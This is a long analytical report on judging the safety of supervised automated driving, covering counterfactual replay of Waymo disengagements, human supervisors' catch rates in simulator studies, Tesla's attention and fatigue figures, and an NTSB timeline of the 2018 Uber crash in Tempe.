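With a safety driver, the cars had 19 real contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million. Without a safety driver, they would have had an estimated 46 contacts over the same distance, or 7.5 per million, about 2.4 times as many. That rate predicts half a contact in the 65,000 miles the cars drove without a safety driver. There was one, but 65,000 miles is too little driving to test the estimate. By this estimate, the safety drivers prevented 27 of the 46 contacts, or 59%. If nobody in the car could have prevented the 13 real rear-end collisions on supervised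 miles, the safety drivers prevented closer to 82% of the preventable contacts.

### A worked example with 2,000 interventions

A hypothetical fleet drives a million miles and logs 2,000 interventions. Its analysts replay a random sample of 100 with the intervention removed, and three of the replays end in contact. Three per cent of 2,000 is 60, so they estimate that the interventions prevented 60 contacts per million miles.

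The 95% interval for the number of interventions that prevented a contact runs from about 12 to 170, or 0.6% to 8.5% of the 2,000. A sample of 100 would include three or more such interventions only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.5%. Replaying 1,000 interventions and finding 30 contacts would narrow the interval to about 41 to 85.

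To estimate the machine-alone crash rate, analysts add the fleet's real crashes to those predicted by replaying the interventions, then subtract any real crashes that supervisors caused by intervening wrongly. They can identify these by replaying the real crashes too, since a crash caused by a needless takeover should not happen in a replay where the machine keeps driving.

Random samples work badly when avoided contacts are rarer. At Waymo, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or one every 226 miles. A random sample of 100 would have had about a 90% chance of containing no contact. Waymo avoids this problem by analysing every disengagement, but people often have to check the results. *Safety Evaluation Using Counterfactual Simulations* (2023), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, is about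 how an analyst with less time can choose cases more cleverly.

Suppose 50 of the 2,000 interventions look like emergencies. The analysts replay all 50 and find 40 contacts, then replay 50 of the other 1,950 and find none. They now know of at least 40 avoided contacts, instead of 12. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the takeovers that looked harmless, because by the rule of three, up to 6% of them could also have prevented a contact, which would add up to 117 more.

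All these intervals assume that the simulator gets each case right.

### Assumptions about other drivers

Waymo's models gave a single response for each situation, which is simple to report but hides the judgements behind it. In the wrong-way case, the simulated Waymo car brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph. The analysts assumed that the other driver was impaired or tired and would not have swerved. That is reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road late at night, but a different assumption could have removed this collision, one of the eight most serious events.

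*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), from Nuro, another developer of automated vehicles, uses a range of responses instead. It simulates each conflict with many reaction times and braking strengths, and weights each result by how common that response is. In one replay, the car began a right turn into traffic and then stopped unnecessarily. The model estimated an 8.5% chance of an injury collision, so the event counts as 0.085 of a collision.

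They tested the model on human driving, where the outcomes are known. For 82 scenes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' trips, it predicted 17.15 collisions, and there had been 17. The model predicted 12.6 collisions in the 17 scenes that ended in one and 4.6 in the 65 that did not. This would be expected if luck decided some of the outcomes, but it means the total is right only if the sample has the right mix of crashes and near-misses. The sample had about four near-misses for each crash, while the SHRP2 conflicts it was drawn from had 15. If the sampled scenes were typical, applying the model's average predictions to all those conflicts would give about 59 collisions, when there were 33. In a set of dashcam scenes that were mostly crashes, the model predicted 79 collisions when there were 131, or 40% too few.

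Roy-Singh and colleagues did not use Nuro's own test logs for this check because expert safety drivers react faster than most people, and their takeovers keep the logs from showing what would have happened otherwise.

Other driver models can produce too many crashes or too few. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that two earlier scenario generators produced drivers who showed little emergency response just before impact. In a replay, such drivers would turn near-misses into crashes. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another that brakes. With the default settings, the model of the following driver kept such large gaps that the cars never made contact. The simulation gave realistic risks only when the drivers were varied from timid to aggressive.

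### Simulators that learn from recorded driving

Once the simulated car leaves the path that the supervisor drove, the recorded camera images no longer match its position. Newer simulators therefore generate the view from the car's new position and update the scene after each move, a method called closed-loop simulation. This removes the mismatch but adds another source of error, because the driving software now reacts to artificial images.

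In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated images affect the outcome of a run. They ran the same driving software against the same movements of another car and changed only how the simulator drew that car. With an older method, which leaves flaws on sides of the car that were not recorded in the log, 42 of 54 runs ended in a collision, compared with 20 of 54 with a more complete model of the car. The researchers specified the other car's movements themselves, so neither result can be checked against a real drive.

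Some simulators learn to predict the whole scene from recorded driving. Those recordings have the same gap as crash records from supervised driving, because drivers and safety operators resolve most dangerous situations before anyone gets hurt. The simulator therefore learns that dangerous situations usually end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on 100 real crashes. Half a second before impact, and given the car's real path, the existing models Vista and GEM predicted a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. In some of their predictions the other vehicle faded out of view, and in others the car slowed down, contrary to the path supplied.

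The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, then trained a model on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, and it predicted 86% of the collisions. It also predicted collisions in 8% of 50 similar clips that had none, compared with 2% for Vista. On 100 other clips of routine driving, no model predicted collisions in more than 1%.

Those false collisions matter a great deal in replay because most interventions prevented nothing. Suppose that 60 of the invented fleet's 2,000 interventions prevented a contact, and that each model makes errors at the rates above. The corrected model would find 52 of the 60 but add 155 false ones, for a total of 207. Vista would find five and add 39, for a total of 44. Vista's total is much closer to 60, although it misses nearly every real case. Error rates on real interventions would differ from those on these test clips, but a plausible total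 is not enough to validate a simulator. Developers need to publish both the share of real collisions their simulator reproduces and the share of safe events it turns into collisions.

### Errors that replay misses

Replay also depends on what the car recorded. Suppose low sun blinds a camera and the driver brakes for a child the system never detected. The child is missing from the log, so the simulated car drives on without hitting anything, and the analyst counts the takeover as needless. A car with poor perception could therefore look safer in replay than it is. A separate camera or a note from the driver would help catch such cases.

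A replay can also miss the danger when the driver intervenes early. If the car drifts into the wrong lane 200 metres before a junction and the driver corrects it at once, a replay of a few seconds will end before any conflict develops. A longer replay helps only up to a point, because other people's behaviour becomes harder to predict. Schwall and colleagues consider their models feasible because the models cover such a short time. If an owner switches the system off before every difficult junction, the machine has made no error there to replay.

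Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software version that was on the car that day. They explain that using the latest version could have been misleading, because engineers had already used what they learned from the 2019 takeovers to improve it. The drawback is that the results describe software that Waymo has since changed. A developer could keep some takeovers hidden from its engineers and use them to test each new version. But these would still be situations that the old software got into, and a new version may make mistakes in other situations, which only more driving would reveal.

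### Clip review and surrogate measures

Expert reviewers can sometimes see what a replay misses, such as the child in the glare, if the video is good enough. But they can't see what the car would have done next. Reviewers outside the company may not have video. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), from a centre at the US Department of Transportation, used the disengagement reports that developers had filed in California to study takeovers by test drivers.

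Reviewers can be tested on events with known outcomes to find out how far to trust their judgments. They could watch clips of real crashes and near-misses, stopped two seconds before the critical moment, and say how each one ended. This would soon identify any reviewer who always expects a crash.

Surrogate measures replace judgement with a calculation. The best known is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a queue and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A computer can calculate this for every takeover in a fleet.

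*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened real takeovers in a similar way. It kept those in which the car had been closing on the vehicle ahead by at least half a metre per second, for one second, shortly before the system switched off. Of the 308 disengagements in the main sample, the driver braked first in 209, pressed the accelerator first in 15, and steered without touching a pedal in 18. The other 66 had no recorded input in the last two seconds before the system switched off. Half a metre per second is only about 1 mph, so most of these shrinking gaps may have been harmless.

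Time to collision can also miss danger. If one car follows another five metres behind at the same 70 mph, time to collision is undefined, but they will probably crash if the one in front brakes hard. Like hard braking, the measure depends on how early the supervisor steps in.

Roy-Singh and colleagues point out that surrogate events are much more common than crashes, so a developer can use them to compare software versions over fewer miles. But they consider these events inadequate on their own for estimating absolute risk, because linking them to crashes takes a lot of data. Surrogate events are better suited to deciding which takeovers to replay first.

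### What an outside auditor would need

Waymo supplied the cars, the simulator and the models of other drivers, and it judged who had contributed to each event. It published diagrams of the most serious events and invited other researchers to draw their own conclusions. But its driver models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the simulations with different assumptions to see whether the count of 29 would halve or double.

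An auditor would need:

- every takeover in the period and the miles driven, so that the developer can't choose which cases to replay;
- sensor data and video from before and after each takeover, ideally including a camera that the driving software doesn't use;
- the software version that was on the car, or a way to make the developer run it on cases the auditor picks;
- the models of other road users, with settings that the auditor can change;
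- the simulator's results on real crashes and on uneventful driving, including its misses and false collisions;
- the rules for leaving cases out.

The last item is already accepted practice in related work. *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* (Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues) sets out common methods for testing safety technology by simulation. It requires analysts to document where their data came from and how they selected it, because differences in data processing can make two studies incomparable even when they use the same models.

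With this material, an auditor could rerun every case twice, once with other drivers reacting half a second faster and once with them reacting half a second slower. If the invented fleet's 60 avoided contacts became 20 in one run and 140 in the other, the developer should report that range alongside the sampling interval.

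## Measuring how well people supervise

The share of contacts that Waymo's safety drivers prevented in replay is an estimate of their catch rate, but Waymo had selected and trained these drivers. Most of the evidence about ordinary drivers comes from simulators and in-car cameras.

### Five steps to a catch

To catch an error, a driver has to look in the right direction, notice the hazard, judge that the machine won't handle it, and act correctly and in time.

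| Step | How it can fail | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | The driver is reading a message. | Cabin cameras and eye trackers |
| Noticing | The driver faces the road but is thinking about something else. | Questions about the scene when a simulator pauses |
| Judging | The driver sees a pedestrian and assumes that the car has too. | Silent failures in a simulator or on a test track; ratings of video clips |
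| Acting in time | The driver's hands are in their lap. | Takeover times |
| Acting correctly | The driver brakes when only steering would help. | The car's path after the takeover, and whether it hits anything |

Small losses at each step compound. Suppose that when the machine errs, 97% of drivers are looking, 98% of those notice the hazard, 97% of those realise that the car won't handle it, 95% of those act in time and 97% of those do the right thing. The catch rate is then 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 85%. A cabin camera would show nearly all of these drivers watching the road, yet they would miss about one error in seven. To catch 99% of errors, they would need to succeed at each step about 99.8% of the time.

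### The motorcycle experiment

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people aged 23 to 36 drive along a simulated rural road in a virtual-reality headset. The car held 50 km/h by itself, and the participants, who had a steering wheel but no pedals, overtook slower traffic. In eight of their nine drives, the automation also steered. Once in each of those eight, the car headed for a motorcycle without warning, as if the automation had failed to detect it, and would hit it unless the driver steered away.

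The researchers compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously. In "traded control", the automation stops steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and resumes after the driver eases off. Under traded control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later and came closer to hitting the motorcycle. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to decide when the driver had responded.

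George and colleagues' experiment included 192 failures, but they don't report how many ended in a collision, so their results don't give a catch rate. The results do show that a driver's own sense of control is a poor substitute for a catch rate, since participants who reacted later tended to feel more in control, perhaps because a late correction has to be a large one.

The researchers also told participants that the system was still in development, that it might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. After a drive or two, participants could have worked out that every automated drive contained a failure. They met one every 1.4 km, whereas the owner of the machine in the earlier example, which makes 20 crash-causing errors per million miles, would meet one every 50,000 miles. Owners see smaller mistakes much more often, which helps to keep them alert, but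 those also become rarer as the system improves.

Drivers react faster when they expect to have to brake. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites a German review of 160 sources on reaction times in ordinary driving. Drivers who strongly expected to brake took about 0.7 seconds to react, while surprised drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes half a second too late hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h instead of stopping just short of it. An experiment that warns its participants will therefore probably overestimate the catch rate of ordinary owners.

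Some researchers avoid giving that warning. *How Can I Trust You?* tested 40 drivers with little or no experience of automation and told them nothing about the system's limits. The drivers completed two drives at different levels of risk, then a third in which the automation failed either near the beginning or near the end. This lets researchers compare drivers whose trust has had time to build with drivers who meet a failure early. But each drive lasted about 15 minutes, far less than the months over which an owner gets used to a car.

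### Why one simulator gives 85% and another gives zero

In *From Awareness to Intent*, 48 drivers each met six silent failures on a simulated city route. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and in another the car drove towards roadworks. Drivers took over in 186 of 218 events, or 85%, according to the published totals. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first.

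Six failures for each of 48 drivers should make 288 events, so the totals leave out 70. Depending on what happened in those 70, the true share could be from 65% to 89%. The drivers had also practised on one silent failure beforehand, and their average age was 27.

A takeover in this study was only the start of an attempt to avoid a crash. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down, and the researchers treated the hazard as avoided. The average lead time, which appears to be the time left before impact, was 1.1 seconds. A car going 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared must start braking at least one second before it would hit the obstacle. Some of the 186 takeovers would probably have come too late, so 85% is closer to an upper limit on the catch rate than to the rate itself.

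Paula and colleagues let the failure unfold and got a very different result, with none of the 32 participants keeping the car out of the oncoming lane. They first drove a VW and a Tesla on a winding country road to see how real systems go wrong, then reproduced the behaviour in a simulator. The system limits sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, so the car runs wide in a tight bend. A message to take over appears only after the car has crossed the centre line.

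A rough calculation shows why. A car taking a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 80 km/h needs a lateral acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared to stay in its lane, but the system provides only 3. If there are 85 centimetres between the side of the car and the line, the car reaches the line in about 0.9 seconds, whereas participants took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer.

By the rule of three, zero successes among 32 people means that probably no more than about 9% of similar drivers would stay in their lane. The catch rate for this failure could still be high on an empty road, because a car that strays into the oncoming lane would have nothing to hit. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because one counted drivers who started to act and the other counted drivers who kept the car in its lane during a failure that left them less than a second to respond.

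Paula and colleagues also tested whether drivers act correctly. While the system was on, the car braked hard for no reason, and the right response was to override the braking by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 participants, 25 failed to do so. The researchers had given half of the participants the kind of information found in a car's manual, so at least nine of those 16 failed as well. Accelerating while the car brakes hard goes against habit, and reading about it once doesn't seem to be enough to overcome that.

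### A catch rate depends on the mix of errors

A single catch rate hides a lot of variation, because whether drivers catch a failure depends heavily on how much time they have. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* therefore grades failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. It measured drivers' steering across a wide range of urgency, with and without an extra mental task, and used the results to simulate the outcomes of other failures.

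An analyst could combine results like these with the errors that a real system makes. The numbers here are invented:

| Time before the crash | Errors | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 seconds | 70 | 98% | 1.4 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 20 | 85% | 3.0 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 10 | 40% | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 90% | 10.4 |

An experiment with only slow failures would give a catch rate of 98%, and one with only fast failures 40%. Neither rate would be accurate for this car. The table also shows that errors leaving less than two seconds cause most of the crashes. They make up a tenth of all errors but more than half of those missed.

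### How much time automation costs the driver

Many experiments report how long drivers take to respond, instead of whether they avoid a crash. Paula and colleagues collected several results for driving with and without a Level 2 system:

| Situation | Driving by hand | With the system on |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes and the system doesn't react | 0.8–1.3 seconds is typical for an urgent surprise | 1.0–1.5 seconds longer than by hand |
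| A crosswind pushes the car towards the oncoming lane | 0.69 seconds on average | 1.27 seconds on average |
| The system runs wide in a bend | 0.6–1.2 seconds is typical for an urgent surprise | 1.18–1.74 seconds |

Only the crosswind row gives both figures from the same experiment. It is also the clearest evidence that supervising makes people slower to react, since the drivers who were steering by hand faced the same gust. Another experiment found that drivers with their hands off the wheel took about 0.3 seconds to put them back, and that doing another task at the same time added up to 0.3 seconds more. But one study in the review found that drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as they did in manual driving.

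Average takeover times leave out people who never take over. If 15 drivers in 100 miss the hazard and the others respond in 1.2 seconds, the published average will be 1.2 seconds. Times recorded after an alarm are even less useful for a Level 2 system, because the alarm removes most of the driver's need to look for the hazard, notice it and judge whether to act.

Test tracks let researchers study people in a real car without endangering the public. Feng cites one track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. The study did not show whether they would have taken over any better. Feng also notes that a driver's first movement of the controls is an incomplete measure of readiness, since people need longer to regain steady control of the car.

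### Watching drivers on real roads

Researchers can follow drivers on real roads for months without telling them to expect a failure. The best-known American project of this kind is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Advanced Vehicle Technology project, which has recorded driving on a large scale. According to Xiang and colleagues, most of the recordings show normal driving. They are well suited to studying where drivers look, but they contain few dangerous errors. At 20 crash-causing errors per million miles, researchers would need five million miles of recordings to find 100.

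Disengagements are much more common, so researchers can study drivers' glances around them. But a driver who switches the system off to take an exit has already decided to drive, and will naturally look at the road first. Those glances don't show what drivers are doing when the car makes an unexpected mistake.

Long studies can also show how habits change. Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that drivers took their hands off the wheel more as they got used to the system. The cars allowed this for up to 15 seconds at a time. If drivers need the estimated 0.3 seconds to put their hands back, a car at 110 km/h would travel another nine metres before its driver could steer. Having hands off the wheel makes it harder to act in time, though it doesn't prove that attention has declined.

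Xiang and colleagues tried to measure judgement using online videos. The videos rarely show what the driver perceived, so the researchers asked more than 400 people to watch clips and rate the danger. Their main finding is that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognise a risky situation before the automation went wrong, but this appears to describe the viewers rather than the drivers. Someone watching a short clip cannot feel the car move and does not know how that particular car usually behaves. The viewers also paid more attention to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it was. If drivers do the same, they may overlook a common error that seems minor.

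### Tesla's attention and fatigue figures

Tesla has far more data on owners than any of these researchers do, and it concludes that supervising improves attention. Its European dossier gives three pieces of evidence.

As mentioned earlier, an attention warning came in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of lane changes. The rate was 2.8% off the highway and 2.2% on it. In about three-quarters of the cases with a warning, the car prompted the driver only to hold the wheel. A prompt to look at the road came before 0.6% of lane changes.

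A warning rate depends on the monitor as well as the driver. If Tesla made the monitor stricter, the same drivers would receive more warnings. Tesla gives no figure for other seven-second stretches of driving, so a reader can't tell whether drivers pay more attention before a lane change than at other times.

Tesla studied mirror checks in 28,307 lane changes by engineering cars in Europe. It counted how often the driver looked at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen in the five seconds before crossing the line.

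| Direction | Driving by hand | With FSD on |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

These drivers work for Tesla. The company says that people who aren't trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but they were on demonstration drives, where most people would be more careful than usual. Counting the screen as a safety check is also questionable. It shows what the car is about to do, so a supervising driver has good reason to look at it, but a glance at the screen won't reveal a motorcycle that the car hasn't detected. Tesla could settle this by publishing the figures for mirrors and windows alone.

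The fatigue data do come from North American roads. The monitoring system recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million highway miles with FSD and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving, so the rate with FSD was a third of the manual rate. Drivers may tire less when they don't have to steer for hours, and the lower rate would be a real benefit if it held across the fleet.

But the sample is a small part of the fleet's mileage, which included more than a billion highway miles with FSD in Tesla's collision study, and the dossier doesn't explain how Tesla chose the miles for the fatigue study. If the manual sample included more night driving, some of the difference would come from the time of day. One tired driver can also set off several events on the same trip, so the published interval of 0.31 to 0.36 is probably too narrow. Tesla says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera to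 identify "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include drifting in the lane, the system would detect fewer of them when the machine is steering, however tired the driver is.

Tesla's conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the slower reactions in simulators, because the two sets of evidence cover different people and different steps of supervision. The mirror checks show where trained employees looked before a manoeuvre that the car had signalled with its indicator, while the simulator experiments show how fast other people responded to a mistake that came without warning. A driver who checks the mirror before every lane change can still react slowly when the car runs wide in a bend. A driver can also be wide awake but distracted by thoughts about work.

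### How a better machine can have a worse record

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and their vigilance declines. George and colleagues link this decline to having too little to do, which makes drivers less engaged when they change from driving to monitoring. Over-trust is a separate problem, in which the driver pays attention but assumes the car will cope. Paula and colleagues cite research in which Tesla drivers came to trust their systems more over time and overestimated them.

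Even sensible drivers can trust a machine too much. If it drove alone, the machine with 20 crash-causing errors per million miles would crash 50 times as often as the human driver in the earlier example. Yet nine out of ten owners would drive their first 5,000 miles with it without encountering one of these errors. Their experience would be almost the same with a machine that made a tenth as many.

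Now suppose an update does cut the machine's errors, from 20 to 2 per million miles. Drivers see fewer mistakes of every kind, so they relax, and their catch rate falls from 99% to 85%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per million miles | 20 | 2 |
| Catch rate | 99% | 85% |
| Joint crash rate, per million miles | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 |

Crashes rise by half even though the machine makes a tenth as many errors, because the share of errors that drivers miss has grown 15-fold. Drivers would have to keep catching at least 90% of errors to prevent an increase. The example leaves out wrong interventions and crashes that nobody in the car could prevent.

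At 0.3, the joint crash rate is still below the manual rate of 0.40 in the earlier example, so the increase doesn't mean that owners should go back to driving by hand. The rate also won't keep rising as the machine improves. If the next update cut the machine's errors to 0.2 per million miles, the joint crash rate couldn't exceed 0.2 even if drivers stopped watching altogether. The danger is greatest when the machine is good enough for people to trust it but still makes errors that they need to catch.

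The catch rate can also fall without drivers getting any worse. Suppose that, of the 100 errors in the earlier table, an update removes nine-tenths of those that leave more than four seconds. The catch rate falls from 90% to 75% because the remaining errors are harder to catch, but missed errors also fall slightly, from 10.4 to 9.1. Removing errors in this way can't increase crashes, so the joint record gets worse only if drivers also get worse at catching the errors that remain.

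### Looking for the pattern in real fleets

The research gives good reason to expect some decline, since drivers respond more slowly with the system on and take their hands off the wheel more as they get used to it. Many also know little about the system. Paula and colleagues cite a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which 90% of participants regularly used a partially automated car but did not know or understand the limits described in its manual.

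Tesla's crash record is the main evidence against a decline in driver supervision large enough to outweigh better software. FSD's major collision rate on urban collectors fell between 2024 and 2025, when Tesla released a major new version. If supervision had worsened faster than the software improved, the rate would have risen.

Drivers could still have become worse at catching errors. If the number of errors fell to a quarter, drivers could have missed more than twice the share they missed before, and the collision rate would still have dropped as much as it did. Declining vigilance might also explain why the rate did not fall on highways, where driving is most monotonous, but the change there was small enough to be chance. Separating the effect of fewer errors from that of worse supervision would require intervention counts by software version, which Tesla hasn't published.

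Camera-based monitoring is the main defence against the decline. It can respond directly to a driver who looks away for too long, which a steering wheel sensor can't detect. Tesla argues that because fatigue events are rarer with FSD, the system can safely drop its hands-on-wheel reminders when the camera can see the driver. But the study compared FSD with manual driving, and to test that argument Tesla would have to compare FSD drivers who receive the reminders with those who don't.

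Even a perfect camera would establish only that the driver had looked. In Feng's example, a car prompts its driver to look ahead at some roadworks. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready", which may mean that they have understood the situation or only that they have followed the prompt. A glance becomes weaker evidence of understanding the more often a system prompts people to look up.

Showing drivers what the machine detects might help with the later steps. In *From Awareness to Intent*, some drivers had a display that drew a box around every object the car had detected, so they could see when it had missed a pedestrian. These drivers reported better awareness of the situation than drivers with no display. A display of the car's planned path instead raised trust without a clear gain in awareness, which is worrying because it could make over-trust worse. Neither display had a significant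 direct effect on whether drivers took over, although drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to do so.

A carmaker could measure how driver monitoring affects crashes by giving randomly chosen owners a stricter version and comparing their collision rate with that of other owners. The stricter version would only add more reminders to watch the road, so the main risk would be annoying the drivers who get it.

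### Owners and trained safety drivers

Safety drivers have training and expect the car to make mistakes, and their employer can replace those who do badly. But they watch the road for whole shifts. An owner makes shorter trips, often on the same roads, and may know which junction the car gets wrong.

The available figures don't show whether trained drivers supervise better than amateurs, because they measure different outcomes. Waymo's trained drivers prevented 59 to 82% of contacts in replay, often after another road user had made a mistake. The mostly young amateurs in *From Awareness to Intent* took over in 85% of simulator events, but they had practised on a similar failure and counted as taking over once they began to brake or steer.

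A fair comparison would give both groups the same failures in the same simulator and count collisions. Each person should face only one failure, because someone who has seen one will expect another. It should come after a long, uneventful drive, with no hint that anything will go wrong. The owners should have used such a system for months. About 200 people in each group would be enough to measure a catch rate of 85% to within five percentage points. If both groups caught nearly every failure, the study would have to be much larger, because reliably distinguishing 98% from 99% takes about 2,300 people in each group.

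A modest difference in how often drivers catch the machine's errors can have a large effect on crashes. Suppose a machine makes 2 errors per million miles that would each cause a crash if nobody caught them. If trained drivers catch 95% of these errors, the test fleet will have 0.1 such crashes per million miles. If owners catch 85%, they will have 0.3 in the same car, three times as many.

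## Dividing responsibility for a single crash

A catch rate describes thousands of errors, but courts, regulators and insurers often have to assess a single crash. To divide responsibility for it, an investigator works out what the machine and the supervisor each did, and what each could still have done as the crash approached.

### Building a timeline

1. Put the car's log, the video, the driver's inputs and any phone records on one clock, counting back from the impact.
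2. Find the moment when a person in the driver's seat could first have seen the hazard.
3. Find when the machine should have responded, and what it did instead.
4. Find the last moment at which an attentive person could have acted, allowing for reaction time.
5. Establish what the supervisor was doing up to that moment.
6. Work through the last seconds again with one party behaving properly, to see whether the crash still happens.

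Suppose a car with its Level 2 system on is doing 70 mph when a stopped lorry comes into view eight seconds ahead. To stop comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, the machine must start braking 5.2 seconds before the car would hit the lorry. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, can start as late as 2.2 seconds before. A surprised driver may need 1.5 seconds to react, so to stop in time by braking hard, the driver has to recognise the danger at least 3.7 seconds before.

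Someone driving by hand therefore has 4.3 seconds to notice the lorry and realise it isn't moving. A supervisor may see the lorry at once but expect the car to brake by itself. The first sign that the car won't brake comes at 5.2 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds to decide that the machine has failed. An investigator who asks only how long the hazard was visible will overestimate the time the supervisor had.

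Without the car's log, an investigator may not know that a machine was involved. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an SUV, killing its driver. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that police said the Tesla's driver lost control, while Tesla's federal filing listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Because of the 30-second reporting rule, the filing doesn't prove that the machine steered the car off the road.

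A timeline can support three different findings:

| Finding | Question | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What would have prevented the crash if it had been different? | Safety investigators |
| Duty | Who did less than the law, their job or their role as a manufacturer required? | Prosecutors, regulators and courts |
| Payment | Who compensates the victims, and does anyone pay a penalty? | Courts, insurers and the parties themselves |

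The person or company that caused a crash may not be the one that failed a duty. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure causes a crash without failing a duty. A company that skips a required training course fails a duty, but the missing training may have made no difference to a particular crash.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's log and a camera facing the operator.

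| Seconds before impact | Machine | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
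| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The automated driving system detected the pedestrian early enough but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so a person walking steadily across the road could appear stationary. Uber had also not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered people doing this and their training covered it.

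Uber made the software wait a second before responding to an emergency because the company was worried about false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. Surprised drivers need about a second to start braking, so an operator who waited for the software to detect the emergency would have been too late.

The car might still have avoided the collision when its system recognised the emergency. Based on its recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian, and with the grip that police measured on that road, it could in theory have stopped in about 21 metres. But Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

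Other changes to the machine could have prevented the death. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving so that it and Uber's driving system would not interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's own simulation, software from six months later began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

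An attentive operator could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The two-second estimate starts from the point where the car came out of a bend, because drivers in a bend don't usually look far outside their lane.

This estimate is somewhat cautious. The NTSB allowed 2.1 seconds for the car to stop. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed, so full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact could have been enough. The operator looked up at about the point when even an instant response would have been too late.

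### What each party in Tempe had failed to do

Uber banned operators from using phones and told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator was streaming a television show, according to her phone records. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times.

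The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It would not be, but the timeline shows that she would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been doing the main part of her job, watching the road, during the preceding few seconds.

Uber was also at fault. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one to run more test cars. It had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber knew that operators broke the phone rule because it had caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

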